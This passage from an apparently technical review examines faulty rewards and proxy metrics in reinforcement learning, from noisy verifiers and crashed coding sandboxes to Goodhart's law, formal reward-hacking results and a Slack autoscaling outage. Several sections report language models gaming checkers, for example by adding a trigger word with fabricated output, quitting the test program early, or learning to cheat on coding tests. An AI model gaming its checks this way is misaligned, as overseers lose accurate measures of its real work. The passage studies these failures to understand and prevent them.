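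Lin and colleagues then built a reward with no false positives, which is positive only if the camera image exactly matches the goal image. Exact matches almost never happen, so during training they relabelled some attempts as if the image actually reached had been the goal. They also balanced the two kinds of reward and filtered out likely false negatives. In simulated tasks that included pushing a rope into shape, this worked nearly as well as a reward based on the true state. On a real robot, the same reward without balancing and filtering did much worse and eventually diverged, so false negatives do harm learning when there are many of them.

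Training language models raises the same issue on a larger scale. A program checks each answer to a maths or coding problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker errs at fixed rates. If r* is the correct reward, the expected recorded reward is

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

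where TPR is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones. J plays the part that 1 − p played for the meter. While it is positive, right answers still earn more on average, and the analysis predicts slower learning with the same final accuracy. At J = 0 there is nothing to learn from, and below zero training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code and found the predicted turning point at zero.

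The final accuracy matches only if training continues long enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, lists the scores from that coding experiment at J = 0.3. The model reached 20.8 with a perfect checker, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives did more harm, as with the robot arm, although the difference here is much smaller.

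Fixed error rates are the equivalent of a meter that fails equally often after every action. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made the errors depend on what the model wrote. Their task was to add and subtract decimals, which let them compare each faulty verdict with the correct one. Random errors only delayed learning, even at a rate of 50% in most cases, and so did a checker that rejected right answers in a common format, because the models stopped using that format. False positives that a model could trigger had much worse effects:

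- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every attempt then scored 1, and learning stalled at a mediocre level.
- When it accepted anything containing "Certainly", the models opened with that word and went on doing mostly correct arithmetic. They improved, but less than with a perfect checker.
- When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code along with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

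The "python" checker made few errors at the start because the models rarely wrote that word, so a test on early outputs would have rated it highly. When a trigger worked only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. Likewise, with the compressor, B becomes attractive only if it knocks out the meter often enough to make up for its higher energy use.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. But the meter arithmetic leads to the same conclusion, and it does not depend on the type of learner.

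### False records of what an action did

Training can go wrong even if every reward is correct. Many controllers also learn how the system responds, using records called transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. A transition is false if the equipment did not carry out the recorded action.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an occupied house in Indiana. A learned controller ran the heat pump for a month in early 2025. Each hour it planned how much power to use, predicted the resulting temperature, and sent that temperature to the thermostat as a target. Every midnight it compared its predictions with the measured temperatures and adjusted its model of the house.

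The controller measured temperature in the duct that carries air back to the heat pump, but the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere in the house. Both sensors worked, but the thermostat's often reached the target first, so the thermostat turned the heating off early. If the controller planned an hour of heating to warm the house by 1 °C and the thermostat stopped it after 40 minutes, the house might warm by only two thirds of a degree, and the model would attribute that rise to a full hour of power. Enough such records would make the model underestimate the heat pump's power.

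The controller's estimate of how much sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, which is physically impossible because it would mean the sun cooled the house. Its estimate of the heat capacity rose from an initial 4.8 kilowatt-hours per degree, as one would expect if heating seemed too weak. But the estimate also moved towards the 6.5 that Mulayim and colleagues had found by another method, so the change may have been a correction. They suspect the biased transitions contributed to the implausible estimates, but the lack of deliberate experiments may have contributed too, since the controller never varied the heating just to learn from the result. The trial cannot separate the two causes. The controller still used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), though the occupants reported discomfort three times.

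Lost commands cause a worse form of the same problem. If a network failure stops a command from reaching the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that never happened. A controller with a fixed model would only lose an hour of control. Mulayim and colleagues had five interruptions, totaling about seven days, from failures in outside software or measuring equipment. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using a transition for training.

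Logs can also mislead when every entry is accurate. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a controller for the chilled-water valves of hotels without experimenting on guests, so they built a simulator from the building's records. The simulator predicted what would happen next by looking up the seven most similar moments in the log. The existing control system had opened the valves when rooms were hot, so most records of an open valve came from hot rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes, and for most, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated room.

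The simulator also got energy use wrong. In the raw data, energy use rose with valve opening, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.97, but in the simulator the two moved in opposite directions for 26 of 45 units. A controller trained on those units could have learned that opening the valve saves energy. In one training run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to the controller's actions. Ali and colleagues corrected the energy model by forcing energy use to rise with valve opening, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth.

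They eventually dropped the simulator and trained on recorded transitions, using the command that was carried out. They call these records the one teacher that is always right about causality, which is too strong. A log doesn't show what untried actions would have done, and it can omit factors that mattered. The hotel's exported data had no fan status and treated guest-room fans as always on, but live data showed them off in 23% of control cycles. With the fan off, opening the valve would do little to cool the room. When the paper was written, the controller was running only in shadow mode, with its choices recorded but not carried out, so there are no results for comfort or energy. One of the energy meters was also awaiting repair, and the system records its readings as missing rather than zero, which avoids the error in the compressor example.

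### When the test environment crashes

Language models that write software often train by attempting real programming tasks. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can read files, edit code and run commands. The reward is 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. If the sandbox crashes or times out, the simplest training software also gives the attempt a 0, as it would for bad code.

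The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how common such faults can be. Training the previous version of this coding model had often crashed or made slow progress, and its developers first blamed the learning algorithm. They then audited a sample of attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of attempts, because the disks were about 95% full and the machines were constantly clearing space. In another 6% to 7%, wrong system settings corrupted the test result, in effect flipping the reward. One misalignment could leave the model with empty observations for about 40 more steps.

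After repairs, each of the two main problems fell below 1%, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. These figures only compare training before and after the repairs, so other changes to the training may have contributed. Gupta and Joshi found no study of agent training that varied such errors under controlled conditions.

A crash also affects the attempts that did not crash. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try the same task several times and compares each reward with the others:

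$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage A_i more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three of four attempts succeed and the sandbox crashes during the last one.

| Treatment of the crash | Advantage of each success | Effect of the crashed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | +0.58 | Strongly discouraged, at −1.73 |
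| Score it as 0, then exclude it from the update | +0.58 | None |
| Drop it before calculating advantages | 0 | None |

Only the last option removes the fault completely. The three successes are equally good, so the controller learns nothing from comparing them. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents to operate simulated apps, drops attempts in this order for that reason.

The formula also implies that shared failures do less harm than scattered ones, the opposite of what happened with traffic detectors. If an outage hits all four attempts, they all score 0, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, whereas one crash among successes does change it. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from training on coding tasks, where flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered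 it by 3.0 to 4.7.

Teams handle these failures differently. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives a reward of 0 whenever an attempt ends without a submitted solution, but skips some tasks whose environments were too hard to fix. *LEGO-RL* (2026) stops a faulty environment during set-up, before the model has done anything that training could reward or punish. *SWE-Master* (2026) masks attempts in which the sandbox failed, leaving them out of the update.

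*SWE-Master* also had trouble with attempts that ran into a length limit. They scored 0 because the model had not submitted anything, yet about 24.3% of them had already fixed the problem. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* then made the reward depend on why an attempt had stopped. Gupta and Joshi report that masking every attempt that reaches the limit helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

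*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a model for industrial code, describes software that retries an attempt only if the error is on a fixed list of known system failures, and masks attempts it cannot judge. Other errors count against the model. The report warns that scoring every system failure as 0 penalises whole families of tasks and makes a broken service look like a lack of ability. An earlier version of the checker erred in the opposite direction. It counted an attempt as successful if the test program reported no failure, even if the program had stopped without giving a verdict, so code that made the test program quit early would have earned full marks.

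Discarding crashed attempts also biases training if the model's actions affect how often crashes happen. Suppose running a large set of tests crashes the sandbox 30% of the time, and the agent solves 70% of tasks when it doesn't crash. Without those tests, the agent solves 60% and never causes a crash. If crashes score 0, the average score with the tests is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and training teaches the agent to avoid them. If the team discards the crashes, the average is 0.70 and the agent learns to run the tests.

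Whether to count the crashes depends on their cause. If the training servers are too small, the crashes don't show how the agent will perform elsewhere, and 0.70 is the fair figure. If the agent's own code uses up the memory, it may crash a customer's machine as well, and the failures should count. *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore drops an attempt only when the server software attributes the fault to itself, for example when a process runs out of memory because of another attempt on the same machine. The agent can run any code, so it can cause every kind of failure that the servers can, and the paper's developers know of no way to separate the two exactly.

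## Why optimising a proxy can defeat the objective

The compressor that trips its own power meter is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't explain why the breakdown happens, and the right repair depends on the cause.

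*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can measure only a metric M, and keeps the states in which M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation itself destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. A dead traffic detector under a fixed policy is therefore not a Goodhart effect, because a broken wire, not optimisation, stopped the reading from tracking the queue. The theory applies to a fault only when something selects for the readings the fault produces, such as training, or an engineer who tries several controllers and keeps the one with the best score.

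### Four mechanisms

Suppose an engineer runs a cooling plant on 200 different settings, one per day, and keeps the setting with the largest metered saving. Each reading is the true saving plus a random error, so the winner probably owes its place partly to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. If the true savings and the errors both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true saving behind a reading m is

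$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,m$$

where σ_G² and σ_ε² are the variances of the true savings and the errors. With equal variances, a metered saving of 6% means an expected true saving of 3%. No inexact measure escapes this effect, but it is mild. A higher reading still means a higher expected saving, so the engineer ends up disappointed and not worse off. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction.

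Ordinary sensor noise has this mild effect, but rare large errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, goal and metric become negatively correlated among the highest readings. A meter that goes dead on one day in a hundred, and so records a 100% saving, causes a similar problem. The expected true saving is still 3% when the reading is 6%, but it is zero when the reading is 100%, because the meter was dead. About two of the 200 trials would fall on such days, so the engineer would do better to pick the trial with the tenth-best reading than the one with the best.

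In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a thermometer cannot read above 40 °C and a reward deducts a point for every degree over 26. In normal operation no room gets near 40 °C and every reading is right. But the deduction for a single room cannot exceed 14 points, whether the room is at 41 °C or 60 °C, so a controller under strong pressure to save energy may stop cooling one room completely. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. The same failure can occur with a sound instrument if the model behind the metric is too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a narrow range of data and then optimises far outside it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation,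 and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes how the metric and the goal are related. A cool thermometer is good evidence of a cool room until a controller learns to aim a vent at the thermometer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation if the action sets the metric without affecting the goal, and their example is a teacher who alters test scores. Causal Goodhart also includes the compressor that trips its meter, and any other fault that the controller's own actions cause. It can also occur without a fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on learned rewards, describes a case in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers run longer. If the reward model learns to score length, training produces longer answers that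 are no better.

The adversarial mechanism needs a second agent with different goals. For example, office workers who want more cooling might put a desk lamp under the thermostat. A broken thermometer has no goals, so an accidental fault cannot produce this effect alone, though a person can exploit a fault or cause one on purpose. It is less clear whether a learned controller counts as the second agent. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, a form of metric manipulation, an agent rewarded on a metric finds a cause of it that the regulator overlooked. This describes the household robot in the shower quite well. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional kind hardly resembles the original Goodhart's law. Both complaints seem fair, but the shower robot needs a sensor it cannot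 affect under either label.

### When two rewards are hackable

The four mechanisms explain how a proxy can fail but not how many proxies are at risk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

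$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J_i(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward i. In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). Dead sensors could cause the same omissions. Losing only the kitchen sensor would be safe in this sense, but losing the bedroom sensor as well would not.

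The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. If the kitchen sensor is dead, the first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0), but the second has the higher true reward (1 against 0.5).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, with two exceptions, this happens whenever policies can vary freely. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the policy set contains an open set, meaning a region in which every action probability can shift slightly in any direction, two unhackable rewards must either rank all the policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same score. The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region, so a non-trivial proxy is safe there only if it orders policies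 exactly as the true reward does, as energy in joules does for energy in kilowatt-hours. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result because it mentions only the case where one reward is constant.

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so for any given reward function it rises steadily in one direction. If the returns for two reward functions rise in different directions, a small step from any interior point can increase one return and decrease the other.

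Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any positive distance of the proxy's optimum, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment or a controller's choice of 20 fixed schedules. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every true reward has at least one non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. But the result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the operator's meter may measure a different one. Infinite sets without an open region may or may not allow such a proxy.

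A proxy can be hackable without any hacking occurring. The definition requires only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. A meter that reads 1% high in one operating mode can make an energy reward hackable, yet the controller that minimises the metered energy uses at most about 1% more than the true minimum. A policy with a poor proxy score and an excellent true reward can also make a proxy hackable, even if training would almost never find it. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. They say their definition is arguably too strict and call for experiments on how often hacking occurs.

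*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports such experiments on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. The researchers drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. Almost all of these proxies were hackable by the theorem, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments as optimisation increased. A proxy can therefore be hackable without optimisation causing such a fall. The 19.3% includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled the problems, so it is not an estimate for real plants.

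### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to how engineers choose proxies. A designer usually picks a measure because it tracks the objective in the behaviour seen so far. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start from a reference policy, such as the existing fixed-rule controller, and look at the states and actions it visits. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward over those visits is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for that proxy, has a lower true return than the reference policy:

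$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that would certainly make things worse, but nobody would call it reward hacking. The reference policy's performance also serves as a threshold, because a controller that does worse than the one it replaced was not worth training.

Suppose a plant has 100 states and the reference policy spends equal time in each. The meter works in 99 of them and is dead in the other.

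| States | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, with a dead meter | 2 | −1 |

The reference policy averages 0.51 on the proxy and 0.48 on the true reward. The average product of the two is (49 − 2)/100 = 0.47, so their covariance is 0.47 − 0.51 × 0.48 = 0.2252. The variances are 0.2699 and 0.2696, which gives

$$r = \frac{0.2252}{\sqrt{0.2699 \times 0.2696}} \approx 0.83$$

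Optimising a proxy can make the true result worse even when the proxy's correlation with the objective is 0.83, which would please most engineers. If the controller can choose its state and stay there, it maximises the proxy by choosing the state with the dead meter. That state scores 2 on the proxy but −1 on the objective, far below the previous policy's 0.48.

The controller might first learn to avoid the 50 states worth nothing, which raises both the proxy and the true reward to 1. If it then spends a fraction x of its time with the dead meter and the rest in good states, the proxy rises to 1 + x while the true reward falls to 1 − 2x. Once x passes 0.26, its true reward is lower than the reference policy's.

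Making the fault rarer raises the correlation without improving the optimum. With one dead-meter state in 1,000 and the others split in nearly the same way, the correlation is 0.98 and the optimum still earns −1. If the reference policy never visits the bad state, the correlation is exactly 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) stress in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the definition places no limit on how far proxy and true reward can differ in states the reference policy does not visit, which a strong optimiser may exploit. They also point out that r may be known only approximately in practice. Calculating it requires measurements of the true reward, which are scarce in most systems that need a proxy.

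*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The optimum has to fall below a particular reference policy, so a single badly ordered pair of policies is not enough. The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is the old controller, a new controller that earns 0.6 has hacked its reward if the old one earned 0.7, but not if the old one earned 0.5.

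### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on control tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before both the theorem and the correlation-based definition. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on each one, and scored the policies on the reward they regarded as true. In most tests they varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. None of the experiments involved a broken sensor, so whatever went wrong came from the choice of reward.

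| Task | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell with larger networks? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
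| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the policy controls the acceleration of some cars and simulated human drivers control the rest. The objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, because this can raise the average speed. Suppose merging makes all 20 cars travel at 18 metres per second, while stopping one car lets the other 19 travel at 20. Stopping the car raises the average speed from 18 to 19, even though that car's commute never ends.

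In the epidemic task, the policy could tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because imposing rules before the public can see an outbreak is politically damaging, and the proxy omitted that damage.

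The glucose result is the most debatable. The proxy was a medical measure of a diabetic patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. For a patient who cannot afford insulin, that is a failure. Many doctors would call the same policy an improvement, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whose objective is taken as the true one.

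Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic task, they rounded the controller's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the Atari game, they trained for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose and then fell, although larger networks had not made it fall. In the epidemic task, they increased random testing to give the policy more accurate observations. The proxy barely changed and the true reward fell slightly, so better observations can do some harm when the reward is wrong.

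More capable policies did not always do harm. With the shooting penalty in the Atari game, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points on the true objective. However, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them keep collecting reward for staying alive.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly at some network size, and the policy's behaviour changed in kind. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. Tests on smaller networks alone would have given little warning, so the researchers also built detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for abrupt changes. In the space of visit frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the best policy for a reward normally sits at a corner. A slight change in the reward's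 direction can move the best policy to a distant corner. That explanation concerns changes in the reward, but Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed and enlarged the network. It would still apply if larger networks can reach corners that smaller ones cannot, which is plausible, though neither paper shows it.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a high correlation between proxy and true reward did little to prevent reward hacking. They calculated the correlation across 30 runs of a policy, and it was positive in most of the cases where hacking occurred. It was lower late in training than early on, but usually still high. Only one proxy, average speed on the merging motorway, correlated negatively with its true reward.

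The researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves to study the effect, so one should not expect the same rate of harmful cases, five out of nine, elsewhere.

### What later work confirmed and what it qualified

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated three of these tasks with a reference policy for comparison. They added one task with a language model and another in which a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The robot gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

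| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tried |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy did worse than the reference policy every time, and in traffic the loss was 25 times as large. In the glucose row, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the original setup by making health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy, so the result is not a replication. It is also easier to call a failure, since saving money on insulin left the simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The tomato grid is the only one of the five in which the reward is based on a false picture of the state, as it would be with a faulty sensor.

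Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed on the motorway correlated positively with short commutes and so qualified as a proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation. These findings can both be right, because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the rewards of individual steps under a model of ordinary human driving, while Pan and colleagues correlated the totals of whole runs under learned policies. Anyone who reports a proxy's correlation therefore has to say which policy produced the data.

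Recent work on language models has qualified the claim that more capable systems hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding models a specification and visible tests, then runs hidden tests on their code. Nearly all the models, weak and strong, passed the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, although none closed it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, but found no significant trend over time across all the models it tested. It could not rule out that hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

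These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, because capability means something different in each. A larger traffic network learns the task only from the flawed reward, so extra capacity goes into exploiting that reward. A stronger language model also receives a written specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gap to a better grasp of the specification's intent. Further training on a proxy can still widen the gap. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted small safety tests for language models and trained the models on the visible reward. That reward rose reliably, while the hidden measure of safe performance stayed flat or fell.

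Sudden changes also appear in newer systems. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models on coding problems, five times each. In every run, the model first tried and failed to cheat on the tests, went back to solving the problems, and then learned to cheat successfully. It is difficult to predict when large-scale cheating will begin. *SimHack* (2026) found that a model that cheats more at the start does not necessarily reach that point sooner, and that the timing changes with the learning rate, the order of the training tasks and the number of attempts per task.

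### Proxies outside the reward

All of this work treats the reward as the proxy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) uses a simulated humanoid robot to argue that a training pipeline contains several other proxies. A curriculum gate, which decides when the robot is ready for harder tasks, stands in for competence. An evaluation statistic stands in for robustness, and a reference motion, a recorded or hand-written movement for the robot to copy, stands in for a skill the robot can achieve. Bora says that a proxy diverges when it indicates success but the target is absent. This definition is broader than the usual one because it does not require anything to get worse.

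The reward layer failed in a familiar way. After Bora removed a penalty on twisting at the waist, the robot walked with its waist jammed at the 45° limit on every step. Yet it did better than the corrected version on every logged measure, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

The curriculum gate failed because it averaged the tracking error. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and the gate let it advance if the error, averaged over the joints and the length of the motion, was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1.03 radians), but the average stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. If one joint out of ten misses by an angle e* for 30% of the motion and there is no other error, the average is 0.03e*, so the hip would have to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, to fail the test. The gate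 raised the difficulty seven times, about as fast as its rate limit allowed, and never blocked an advance. Bora concludes that such a gate carries no information about competence. That is right for the record of its decisions, though a gate would also never block a robot that had mastered every level.

In the evaluation, Bora pushed 32 copies of the robot at once to see how many fell. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side toppled 88% of them, but a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side toppled only 50%. All the copies had started together, so each push caught them at the same point in their stride. Adding more copies would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. With randomly timed pushes, pooled over four directions, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%.

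The robot could not follow the reference motion because the hand-written pose for standing on one leg put its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot. Bora made seven changes to the reward, starting positions and exploration, and none got the robot onto one leg. Tilting the supporting leg in the reference by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of the foot. The robot then held its other foot off the ground when it played back the repaired motion with no learned correction.

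The paper is mostly argument, with measurements as illustrations. Its derivations are short and elementary, and they hold for any pipeline that meets their assumptions. The averaging bound, for example, does not depend on the robot. The measurements come from one simulated robot, one sequence of training stages and one random seed, so they prove that each failure can happen but not how often it does. The evidence for the repairs is uneven. Randomising the pushes removed an error that could hardly be real, but Bora gives no comparable before-and-after result for the proposed curriculum gate.

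Bora's claim that all four are proxies "in the same formal sense" is true only under that broad definition. By Bora's account, the badly timed pushes were misleading without any optimisation, and the impossible pose was a specification error that no optimiser could repair. Neither is a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. Both are closer to the case of the dead traffic detector, where somebody trusted a wrong number, although in the push test every part was working.

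## Unresponsive services and automatic scaling

An autoscaler is a controller that adds servers to a computing service when measured load rises and removes them when it falls. Many autoscalers use a proxy for demand: processor use, the share of time a server's processor is busy. This proxy fails when something the servers depend on stops responding. The servers then spend their time waiting, so an overloaded service looks idle even though every reading is accurate.

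### Why a stalled server looks idle

A typical web server handles each request in a thread, and it has a limited number of them. A thread is a strand of work that runs alongside others. Many requests need data from a backend, such as a database. A thread waiting for the backend uses almost no processor time but can't take another request.

Suppose a server has one processor and 100 threads. It receives 60 requests a second, and each uses 10 milliseconds of processor time and waits 40 milliseconds for the database. The processor is busy 60% of the time. Each request occupies a thread for 50 milliseconds, so about 3 threads are in use. Then the database slows down until each request takes 3.33 seconds. The server would need 200 threads to keep up, but it has only 100, so it completes 30 requests a second and its processor use falls to 30%. Requests still arrive at 60 a second, so half of them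 are queueing or failing.

Processor use stays at 60% until the threads run out, which happens here when a request takes 1.67 seconds. By then, thread use has risen from 3% to 100%, so it gives an earlier and more accurate warning.

Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for a widely used system that runs such services, gives the standard scaling rule. Kubernetes scales copies of a program, called pods, but the arithmetic is the same for servers:

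$$n_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil n \times \frac{m}{m^*} \right\rceil$$

Here n is the current number of servers, m is the measured value, m* is the target, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 servers, a target of 60% and a measured value of 30%, the formula gives 20 × 30/60 = 10 servers. That would be correct if demand had really halved, because the remaining ten would run at 60%.

During a stall, every thread on the remaining servers is still waiting, so each server still completes 30 requests a second at 30% processor use. The rule then halves the number of servers again.

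| Servers | Processor use if demand has halved | Processor use in a stall | Requests completed per second in a stall, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 600 |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 300 |
| 5 | not reached | 30% | 150 |
| 3 | not reached | 30% | 90 |

As with the dead traffic detector, the error never corrects itself. The table assumes the database stays equally slow no matter how many servers call it. If too many calls had caused the slowdown, removing servers might help.

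Two features of Kubernetes reduce the danger. Before removing servers, the autoscaler uses the highest server count it has calculated over the past five minutes, so a short stall doesn't cause it to remove any. If it has several metrics, it calculates a count for each and uses the highest. For example, if thread use is the second metric, with a target of 60% and a reading of 100%, the rule gives 34 servers, which overrides the 10 from the first metric. Kubernetes also has cautious rules for missing metrics, but they don't apply during a stall because no metrics are missing.

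### Slack's outage of 4 January 2021

Slack, the workplace messaging service, scaled its web servers according to processor use and the share of worker threads in use. Its autoscaler followed fixed rules, so the outage is an example of a misleading signal, not a learned error. Slack described the outage on its engineering blog, and its formal root-cause report (Slack, 2021) adds times and figures.

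On the first working Monday of the year, Slack users' apps had to download more data than usual after the holidays, and part of the network of Slack's cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became overloaded and dropped packets. Errors began at about 6:00 am Pacific time. Slow requests made up 1% of the total but took about 40% of server time, so on average each lasted roughly 66 times as long as an ordinary one. Slack's monitoring dashboards depended on the same network and failed too.

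At 7:00 traffic rose, as it does every hour when scheduled messages go out, and Slack became unavailable. The web servers' threads were spending longer waiting for backends, so processor use had fallen, and the autoscaler removed some of the servers. Several engineers investigating the fault on those servers lost their connections and then switched off automatic removal.

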